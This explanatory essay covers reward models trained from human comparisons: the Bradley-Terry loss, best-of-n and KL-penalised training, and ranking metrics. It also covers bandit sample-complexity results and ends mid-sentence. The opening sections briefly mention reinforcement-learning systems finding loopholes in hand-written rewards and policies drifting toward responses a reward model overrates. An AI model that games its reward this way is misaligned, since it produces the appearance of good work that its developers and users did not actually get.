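# Should preference learning aim to find the best response or to rank all responses well?

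## How reward models are trained from comparisons and used

Preference learning methods train a model on judgements about which of several options is better. Developers of AI language models use them for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as clarity and tact. Usually, a language model writes a few responses to the same prompt, a labeller compares them, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any response. Training then uses these scores in place of the labeller's judgement, because a labeller could not read every response that a training run produces.

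A developer could train a reward model to identify the best response, to rank all the responses correctly, or to estimate how good each one is. A perfect reward model would do all three, but real ones make mistakes and comparisons cost money, so the developer has to decide which mistakes are most important to avoid.

The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Writing that reward by hand is difficult, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that systems often find loopholes in it. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or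 two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and the answers were just as useful.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a language model that summarised Reddit posts. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to instructions of every kind. They produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and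 its training procedure is still the standard example.

### From comparisons to a score

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the one that supplies the responses and serves as the starting point for later training.

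OpenAI's reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model was another language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.

To learn r from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how scores and choices are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

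P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The logistic function σ flattens out at both ends, so increasing the difference from 3 points to 4 hardly changes the probability.

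Training then looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and in practice it means lowering the average of the following loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chooses A and 1.31 when the labeller chooses B. Suppose a hundred labellers judge the pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the score difference is almost exactly 1. A larger difference would add more loss on the 27 votes for B than it removed on the 73 votes for A, and a smaller one would add more on the 73 than it removed on the 27. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss therefore recovers not only the order of the responses but also score differences that match the log odds of the choices.

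That ideal case requires some labellers to disagree. If all hundred choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

It also depends on having many judgements of the same pair, which developers seldom have. Christiano and colleagues compared their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. But a chess player's rating rests on a long record of games, while a typical response is compared once with a handful of others and never appears again. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it is not obvious why a model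 for ranking players should turn such sparse comparisons into usable rewards. The neural network has to make up for the missing comparisons by applying what it learned from some responses to others that no labeller has judged.

Reward models predict labellers' choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in those four groups and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Part of the error comes from noise in the labels, since two labellers comparing the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time (the match with the worked example is a coincidence).

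The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Even then, the loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so a 2 on a poem and a 1 on a tax question need not mean that the poem is better. However, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the training objective described below.

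### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but each answer takes the computing needed to generate n responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used n = 16 to test 113 reward models this way. A developer can also train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

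Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score were the only goal, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and look for the policy π that maximises

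average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and the average is over prompts and π's responses. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

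This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The proof is short. With a little algebra, the objective for one prompt becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the two policies coincide.

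To see how the two uses differ, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the scores and reference probabilities below. The last four columns give the chance that a user receives each response.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | KL optimum, β = 1 | KL optimum, β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 29% | 3% | 24% | under 1% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 29% | 8% | 57% | 44% |
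| C | 3 | 5% | 42% | 89% | 19% | 56% |

Both methods favour C, and favour it more as β falls or n grows. If C's score rises from 3 to 4, the best-of-n columns don't change, because C was already on top, but C's probability under the KL optimum at β = 1 rises from 42% to 66%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while the solution of the KL-penalised objective also depends on the gaps between them.

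Nobody can compute that solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead move the model toward it in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both OpenAI teams used.

Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to write a response's score as β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this score into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss on the policy. Training lowers this loss by making preferred responses more likely, and rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference policy.

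### Reward models beside verifiers and rubrics

Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as splitting quality into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before the results are combined into a single number.

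According to Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, preference learning shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while checkable rewards improve performance in domains where answers can be verified. Some training recipes combine the two. The last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general use.

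Rubrics compete more directly with reward models because they also apply to open-ended tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that preference reward models apply almost anywhere, but need preference data and can be opaque. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports consistent gains from replacing a learned reward model with a rubric-guided judge during reinforcement learning. Developers who use rubrics still have to choose between finding the best response and ranking all responses well. Rubric scores are also imperfect and used to select responses or train a policy, and their errors can fall at the top of the ranking or further down.

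### The loss and the policy

Developers usually train a reward model by minimizing a pairwise loss, but users care about the policy. Ouyang and colleagues so judged InstructGPT mainly by how often labellers preferred its responses to those of a baseline model. Stiennon and colleagues had already urged researchers to pay more attention to how a training loss relates to the behaviour they want. They were discussing models that imitate human text, but the advice applies equally to the reward model's loss.

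When a labeller ranks nine responses, only 8 of the 36 resulting pairs include the best response. The other 28 compare responses that best-of-n selection would discard if the best one were among the candidates. The loss weights all 36 pairs equally, so it gives no priority to the top of the ranking. The 28 pairs are still useful, because a comparison between two mediocre answers can train the network to score invented facts lower, which also helps it score good answers more accurately.

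It also gives no priority to the responses that the trained policy will write. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from models that had only been trained to imitate human answers, and reinforcement learning then moves probability towards responses that such models seldom produce. In the toy case above, response C makes up 5% of the reference policy's responses and 89% of the optimal policy's at β = 0.5. A reward model could give C a very inaccurate score and still do well on average across pairs from the reference policy, since about nine in ten of those pairs would not contain C.

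## Three targets: the top response, the whole order, the utilities

How much a scoring error matters depends on what the developer wants from the reward model. Suppose a prompt has five possible responses. Their true rewards (the quality a reward model should estimate) are 10 for A, 9 for B, 4 for C, 3 for D and 0 for E. A and B are good, C and D are mediocre, and E is useless.

### An error measure for each target

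A developer who wants the best response will look at top-1 accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives its highest score to the truly best response in a set. This measure counts all misses equally, whether the model chooses B or E. Simple regret measures the size of the miss by subtracting the true reward of the chosen response from that of the best available one, so choosing B gives a regret of 1 and choosing E a regret of 10. The term comes from the theory of bandits, problems in which a learner tries several options before settling on one.

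The usual measure for the whole order is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. Statisticians often instead report Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect order, 0 when half the pairs are right and −1 for a complete reversal.

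For utilities, the natural measure is squared error, the average of (score − true reward)². *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) compares it with a pairwise error that counts half a mistake when the reward model ties two responses of different quality. The paper averages both errors over responses from the reference policy, so responses the policy rarely produces hardly affect either one.

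Two reward models rank the five responses differently. Model 1 ranks them A, E, D, C, B. Its top response is correct, so its regret is zero, but it reverses the order of the other four. Only the four pairs that include A are right, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 40% and a tau of −0.2. Model 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, E. It gets 90% of pairs right and has a tau of 0.8, but its top response is wrong and its regret is 1.

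Model 1 is the better choice if all five responses are available, since it picks A and Model 2 picks B. But a system that samples responses may have only some of them to choose from. The table gives the average true reward of the response each model picks when the system draws a few of the five at random, without repeats.

| Responses drawn | Random choice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
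| 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

With two responses, Model 1 does worse than choosing at random, because six of the ten possible pairs lack A and it picks the worse response in each of them. It does better than Model 2 only when the sample is certain to include A. A language model can write so many different answers to most prompts that the best possible one will almost never be in the sample, so a reward model that could recognise only that answer would be of little use.

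### How the targets are related

Exact utilities determine the order, and the order determines the top response, but neither implication holds in reverse. Model 1 has the right top response and the wrong order. Model 3 scores responses A to E 100, 5, 4, 3 and 0, which is the right order but with the wrong utilities. It will pick the best response from any set, but it fails when the choice is between chances of getting different responses. It gives an even lottery between A and E an average score of 50, far above the 5 it gives B for certain, although the lottery's true value is 5 and B's is 9.

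Finding the top response in every possible set is a much stronger requirement than finding it in one set. The possible sets include all the pairs, and a model that picks the better response from every pair has the whole order right. The choice between targeting the top response and targeting the whole order therefore depends on which sets the reward model will face, and the two targets are the same if it might face any set.

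These relations hold for perfect models but can fail when models make small errors. Model 4 scores the responses 9.4, 9.6, 4, 3 and 0. Its mean squared error is 0.144, compared with 14.16 for a model that gives every response the average reward of 5.2. Yet Model 4 ranks B first, so its regret is 1, the same as Model 2's.

Sriraman and Block prove that a low pairwise error does not guarantee a low squared error, or vice versa. A reward model that multiplies every true reward by 1,000 orders all responses correctly but has an enormous squared error. For the converse, they construct a case with one kind of excellent response and many ordinary ones, where the ordinary responses' true rewards all lie within a tiny interval. The reward model randomly adds or subtracts a small amount, just large enough to outweigh the differences between ordinary responses. The squared error can be made arbitrarily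 small, but the model still puts about a quarter of the pairs of ordinary responses in the wrong order. If nine in ten responses are ordinary, at least 20% of all pairs are in the wrong order.

Those mistakes matter little, because the misordered responses are nearly equal in quality. When the true gap is wide, a small squared error does prevent misordering. To reverse B and C, whose rewards differ by 5, a model's errors on the two would have to add up to at least 5, which would make the mean squared error over the five responses at least 2.5. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves more generally that lowering the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on pairwise misordering.

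A tiny pairwise error, on the other hand, can accompany a large loss of true reward. Sriraman and Block prove this with a reward model that gives the same top score to a whole group of responses, a few of which are worthless. If the group makes up a tenth of all responses and one in a hundred of its members is worthless, the pairwise error is only 0.1%, but the scores can't be used to avoid the worthless responses. The loss is large only because the proof lets the true reward of the good responses grow without limit. If each good response were worth 10, picking at random from the group would lose 0.1 on average.

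### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers call a reward model calibrated in two senses. In the first, its predicted preference probabilities are correct, so among pairs where it predicts a 73% preference for one response, labellers choose that response 73% of the time. In the second, differences between its scores match differences in true reward, which makes the scores calibrated utilities.

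*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the two coincide if labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The assumption fails when a difference is easy to see but unimportant. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly every labeller would favour: removing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. The choice frequencies are the same, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally large.

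Whitfill and Slocum asked about the size of preferences directly. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than a plain choice. A model trained on the stated prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the prices contain consistent information that the choices lack. It is weaker evidence that the prices measure true reward, because the test treated the prices as the right answer and nobody had to pay them. Squared error also depends on units, so part of the gap could come from the scale of the choice-trained model's Bradley-Terry scores.

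They also report that the prices, pooled over all pairs, do not follow a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That argument seems mistaken, because the model restricts the noise in judgements of a given pair but not how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Which changes to the scores matter

Another way to compare the targets is to ask how far a developer could alter the scores without affecting the result.

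| What the developer uses | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Top response or order, for each prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Choices between lotteries over responses to one prompt | Multiplying all scores by a positive number, adding a constant |
| Bradley-Terry probabilities | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| Optimal policy under a KL penalty with fixed β | Adding a constant for each prompt |
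| Squared error | None |

Doubling every score has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as halving β, so a developer who tunes β can ignore the overall scale. The constant for each prompt needs no tuning. Rafailov and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation sets it to the value that makes the normalising factor Z(x) equal 1.

Other increasing transformations keep the order but can greatly change the optimal policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the slightly better response over the other by 10. Wang and colleagues propose replacing the score with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference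 response. This keeps the order but reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01.

A transformation like this one is nonlinear, so adding a constant such as 5 to all of a prompt's scores beforehand changes the resulting policy. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine that constant, so Wang and colleagues fix it by subtracting the reference response's score from every score. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of sampled responses' scores.

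### What comparisons can reveal

A developer cannot learn some properties of the true reward from comparisons, however many they collect. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of how people choose "identifiable" if unlimited comparisons would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

If labellers never make mistakes, every comparison of A with B favours A, and repeating it adds nothing. The ten possible comparisons establish only the order A, B, C, D, E. Both the true rewards and Model 3's scores of 100, 5, 4, 3 and 0 fit that data perfectly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that noiseless comparisons also give only ordinal information in sequential decision problems.

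Labellers who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than labellers who never do, because only the rate at which they pick the worse response gives information about the size of the utility gaps. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 99.3%, C over D 73% and D over E 95%. These frequencies correspond to the true gaps of 1, 5, 1 and 3. They also rule out Model 3, whose scores imply that practically nobody would choose B over A.

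Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a rival to the Bradley-Terry model that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 99.3% of the time, the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B under the normal curve, and five times under the logistic. A developer could in principle find out which curve is right, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The normal curve therefore predicts that A beats C 99.9% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 99.75%. But telling these apart would take thousands of judgements of one pair, and most pairs in real datasets are judged only once.

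The problem gets worse if the noise varies between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both an average reward and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the two. It therefore adds judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds. The chances of clearing each threshold give two equations, which are enough to solve for the average and the spread.

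Comparisons of lotteries would also reveal utilities without any assumption about noise. A developer could offer a labeller a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and E otherwise. If the labeller is indifferent when p is 0.9, B's utility is nine-tenths of the way from E's to A's. Enough such answers determine utilities up to a positive rescaling and a constant, if the labeller chooses by average utility. Skalse and colleagues apply this result, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, to reward learning.

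Even the order depends on an assumption, namely that labellers usually favour the better response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies labellers who examine some pairs closely and judge others by habit, for instance by favouring a familiar format or a concise answer. A habit like that can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still put pairs in the wrong order, whenever its pull is stronger than the difference in quality that the labeller notices. Without further restrictions, comparisons cannot separate quality from attention and habit. (Nor can any single score represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

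### The argument that order is enough

Utilities are hard to recover, but Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need them. They call a reward model order-consistent if it orders responses as the true reward does. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The purpose of a reward model is to help optimise a language model's responses.
2. An increasing transformation of the true reward may give the wrong preference probabilities, but it leads to the same result when used for optimisation.
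3. A score is an increasing transformation of the true reward if it puts every two responses in the right order, including responses to different prompts.
4. Labellers are at least as likely to be right as wrong about any two responses, and the wider the gap in true reward, the more likely they are to be right.
5. So a developer can aim for a model that agrees with the labellers' choices as often as possible, and need not predict probabilities accurately.

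The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to do this, but Sun and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier would do as well. They compare the situation to image classification, where many neural networks are overconfident but people still use them because their answers are accurate.

The third step is a matter of logic, though the usual comparisons, made within one prompt, can't establish an order across prompts. The fourth step allows both the logistic and the normal curve, so it is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it excludes labellers whose habits make them favour the worse response.

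With unlimited data, the fifth step follows almost immediately. If labellers favour the better response in every pair, even just 60% of the time, no model can agree with them more often than one that has the true order. Sun and colleagues prove only a weak guarantee for models that fall short of this. A model that agrees with 99.5% of the labels is guaranteed to order only about 70% of pairs correctly, and even that requires labellers to be right about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Two such labellers would agree about 95% of the time if their errors were independent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to such data, although a reward model trained on it may still get the order mostly right.

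The second step holds for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the responses, and for a policy that is free to give all its probability to the best response for each prompt. It can fail for a policy trained with a KL penalty, which has to divide its probability among responses. The example from Wang and colleagues shows that two scores with the same order can lead to very different divisions. The step can also fail when a policy can't tell two prompts apart and has to weigh a gain on one against a loss on the other. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, noiseless comparisons can then leave the policy far from the best achievable one.

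Sun and colleagues' experiments, which included more than 12,000 runs, could not have exposed a failure of this step. They judged every reward model by best-of-n with n = 500, so an increasing transformation of the scores would not have changed any result. They chose best-of-n partly because training a separate policy for each run would have taken too much compute. Their results are good evidence about which losses recover a useful order, but they don't show whether a useful order is enough for reinforcement learning.

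## What it costs to find the best response and to rank them all

A developer with a tight labelling budget has a reason to aim only for the best response, since finding it should take fewer judgements than ranking them all. Statisticians have worked on both tasks since the 1950s, and much of the modern theory concerns bandit problems, in which a learner faces a fixed set of options, called "arms". Each arm has an unknown mean reward, and each sample of it returns that mean plus noise. The arms could be five responses to one prompt, and a sample could be one labeller's verdict on whether a response is acceptable. A response with a mean of 0.90 would then be acceptable to 90% of labellers.

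Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, distinguish two versions of the problem. With fixed confidence, the learner accepts some chance of error δ, such as 5%, and tries to name the best option with as few samples as possible. With a fixed budget, the learner has a number of samples set in advance and tries to minimize the chance of error. A labelling project usually has a fixed budget.

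### Finding the best option

Successive elimination is a simple method for fixed confidence. The University of Washington lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* credit it to Even-Dar and colleagues (2006). The method works as follows.

1. Put every option in an active set.
2. Sample each active option once and update its average.
3. Calculate how far the averages could plausibly be from the true means. This margin shrinks as samples accumulate.
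4. Remove every option whose average falls short of the leader's by more than the margin allows.
5. Return to step 2 until only one option is left.

The number of rounds an option stays in depends on its gap, the difference between its mean and the best mean. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many samples. With pass-or-fail verdicts, separating means of 0.90 and 0.60 by two standard errors takes about 15 samples of each option, and separating 0.50 and 0.49 takes about 20,000.

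Each option therefore needs a number of samples proportional to 1/gap², and the total is proportional to the sum of these terms. The best option enters the sum with the smallest gap, because the learner has to keep sampling it until it has ruled out the closest rival. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this sum gives the number of samples needed to find the best option, up to a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

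For a fixed budget, Audibert and colleagues propose Successive Rejects, which takes K − 1 phases for K options. In each phase, the learner samples the remaining options equally often and then drops the one with the lowest average. With five options and a budget of 500, each option gets 56 samples before the first rejection. The remaining four reach a total of 70 each before the second, the next three reach 93, and the last two reach 139. The learner doesn't need to know the gaps between the means, but most of the budget still goes to the strongest options. If the means are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the chance of choosing the wrong option is at most about 0.06%, according to the bound in the paper.

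Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that no fixed-budget method can avoid the logarithmic factor on every problem, though many researchers had expected a better method to remove it. Methods can still improve on particular problems. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) reports substantial gains at finite budgets on many of them, though not all, and leaves open how best to balance early rejections against late ones.

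### Near-ties at the bottom and at the top

To rank the options, a learner must separate each one from its neighbours, so the relevant gap for each option is its distance to the nearest neighbour. The table gives 1/gap² for each of the same five options under three goals.

| Goal | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best | 11.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 40 |
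| Find the best two | 6.3 | 100 | 100 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 358 |
| Rank all five | 11.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,111 |

Ranking all five options takes about 750 times as much data as finding the best, and almost all of the difference comes from three poor options that are nearly tied. For finding the best two, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier measure the gap between each chosen option and the best rejected one, and between each rejected option and the worst chosen one. The data needed therefore depends on where the cutoff between chosen and rejected options falls. Choosing the best three would mean separating an option at 0.50 from one at 0.49, which would raise the sum to about 22,600.

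Looking only for the best option has almost no advantage if the near-tie is at the top. For means of 0.90, 0.89, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, the sum is 20,017 for finding the best option and 20,075 for ranking all five. But confusing the top two does little harm, since a learner that discards the three weak options and tosses a coin between the other two will be wrong half the time but have an average simple regret of only 0.005.

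Some researchers therefore accept any option whose mean is within a tolerance ε of the best. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier describe a lower bound for this relaxed goal in which an option contributes 1/ε² if it is nearly tied with the best and 1/gap² otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the sum for the example with two leaders falls from 20,017 to 817.

Ranking benefits from the same tolerance. If a learner may leave options within 0.05 of each other in either order, the ranking sum in the first example falls from 30,111 to 1,311. That is still 33 times the sum for finding the best response, down from 750 times. Most of the original difference came from putting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 in exactly the right order, which hardly anyone choosing between responses would need.

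### Regret during and after the test

Much of bandit theory aims instead to earn as much reward as possible while sampling. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. Doctors testing treatments on severely ill patients want those patients to get the better treatment, so every poor choice during the trial adds to the loss, and the total is the cumulative regret. A company testing face cream formulas cares only about the one it will eventually sell, and the loss from that final choice is the simple regret.

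Bubeck and colleagues prove that these goals conflict. The smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in the worst case. The best option may return only failures at first, and a method that avoids options that look poor will then rarely try it again. The methods with the lowest cumulative regret take only about log n of their n samples from poor options, so a run of about log n failures can mislead them. The chance of such a run falls only as a power of n, and simple regret can fall no faster. If the learner divides its samples evenly, the chance of choosing the wrong option falls exponentially with n.

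This result applies to large budgets. Bubeck and colleagues also found that at small or moderate budgets, methods designed for low cumulative regret can give lower simple regret than sampling every option equally often.

Paying labellers to compare responses costs the same whether the responses are good or bad. But when a company tests responses on its own users, some users get the bad ones, much as some patients get the worse treatment when doctors test treatments.

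The chance of choosing the wrong option in a test limits the average reward lost by doing so, called the average simple regret. Audibert and colleagues point out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the chance of error and at least that chance multiplied by the smallest gap in average reward between the best option and any other. When that gap is 0.01, the two limits differ by a factor of 100, so a guarantee about either the error or the regret may give only a loose guarantee about the other.

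### Noisy comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and a comparison gives no direct measurement of either response's mean. Results about cost therefore need assumptions about how the chances of winning fit together. Call the chance that one option beats another, minus 50%, its edge. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, assume that the options have a true order and that two conditions hold whenever A is better than B and B is better than C:

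- Strong stochastic transitivity: A's edge over C is at least as large as A's edge over B and B's edge over C.
- The stochastic triangle inequality: A's edge over C is no larger than the other two edges added together.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both. In the earlier example of responses A to E, A's edge over C is 49.75 points. This is larger than either A's edge over B (23 points) or B's edge over C (49.3 points), but smaller than their sum.

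Under these assumptions, a knockout tournament finds an option that loses to the best one by an edge of at most ε. The learner pairs the options at random, compares each pair several times, and sends the winners to the next round. In each round, the best remaining option must either win its match or lose to an option nearly as good, while errors in the other matches do no harm.

The number of pairs halves after each round, so the learner can compare each remaining pair more often. In the design by Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, the number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of about 1.6 each round. Each round therefore uses roughly 0.8 times as many comparisons as the one before, and the whole tournament uses only a constant multiple of the number in the first round. The total is proportional to (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) for n options, and no method can improve on this by more than a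 constant factor.

Ranking all the options requires more comparisons than finding the best one, by a logarithmic factor, because every option has to be in roughly the right place. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues prove that ranking requires at least on the order of (n log n)/ε² comparisons, and they give a method that comes close. In *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) study the intermediate problem of finding the best k options in any order. Their method compares every option with a randomly chosen one and classes it as clearly better, too close to call or clearly worse. It then continues only with the group that contains the boundary between the best k options and the rest.

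The last column of the table gives the logarithm for 1,000 options and a 5% chance of error.

| Goal, with tolerance ε | Comparisons, up to a constant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Best option | (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) | 3.0 |
| Best ten | (n/ε²) · log(10/δ) | 5.3 |
| Whole order | (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) | 9.9 |

If the hidden constants were equal, ranking 1,000 options would take about 3.3 times as many comparisons as finding a good one, and ranking nine would take about 1.7 times as many. The ratio also depends on the acceptable chance of error. If that chance is 1/n, finding the best option takes on the order of (n log n)/ε² comparisons, as ranking does, so the two differ by at most a constant factor. For a developer who can tolerate small errors, skipping the full ranking therefore saves much less than it did in the exact example.

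The difference between finding the best response and ranking them all changes again if the learner wants the exact order. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, show that the number of comparisons needed grows with the sum of 1/gap² over all options, with each term multiplied by about log(n/δ). An option's gap is now measured against its closest neighbour, whether above or below it. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form for learners who already know that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so knowing this saves at most a constant factor. Some applications need the exact order, and the paper's example is predicting an election, where a few votes can change the winner.

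Ranking also takes far more comparisons without the triangle inequality. In *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017) prove that under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the number of comparisons needed to find a near-best option among n grows in proportion to n, while the number needed to rank them grows in proportion to n². For 1,000 options, the difference is about a thousandfold. With no restrictions on the probabilities, both tasks can require on the order of n² comparisons.

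Strong stochastic transitivity can fail. Suppose B is a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and C answers the same question in a different style. Labellers might prefer A to B 99% of the time, B to C 52% of the time and A to C 53% of the time. These preferences give a clear order, but strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) says the strong condition is often unrealistic. It assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, which is the weakest assumption under which a global ranking exists.

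### A best response without an order

Even that assumption can fail when people disagree. Imagine three labellers who rank four responses as follows:

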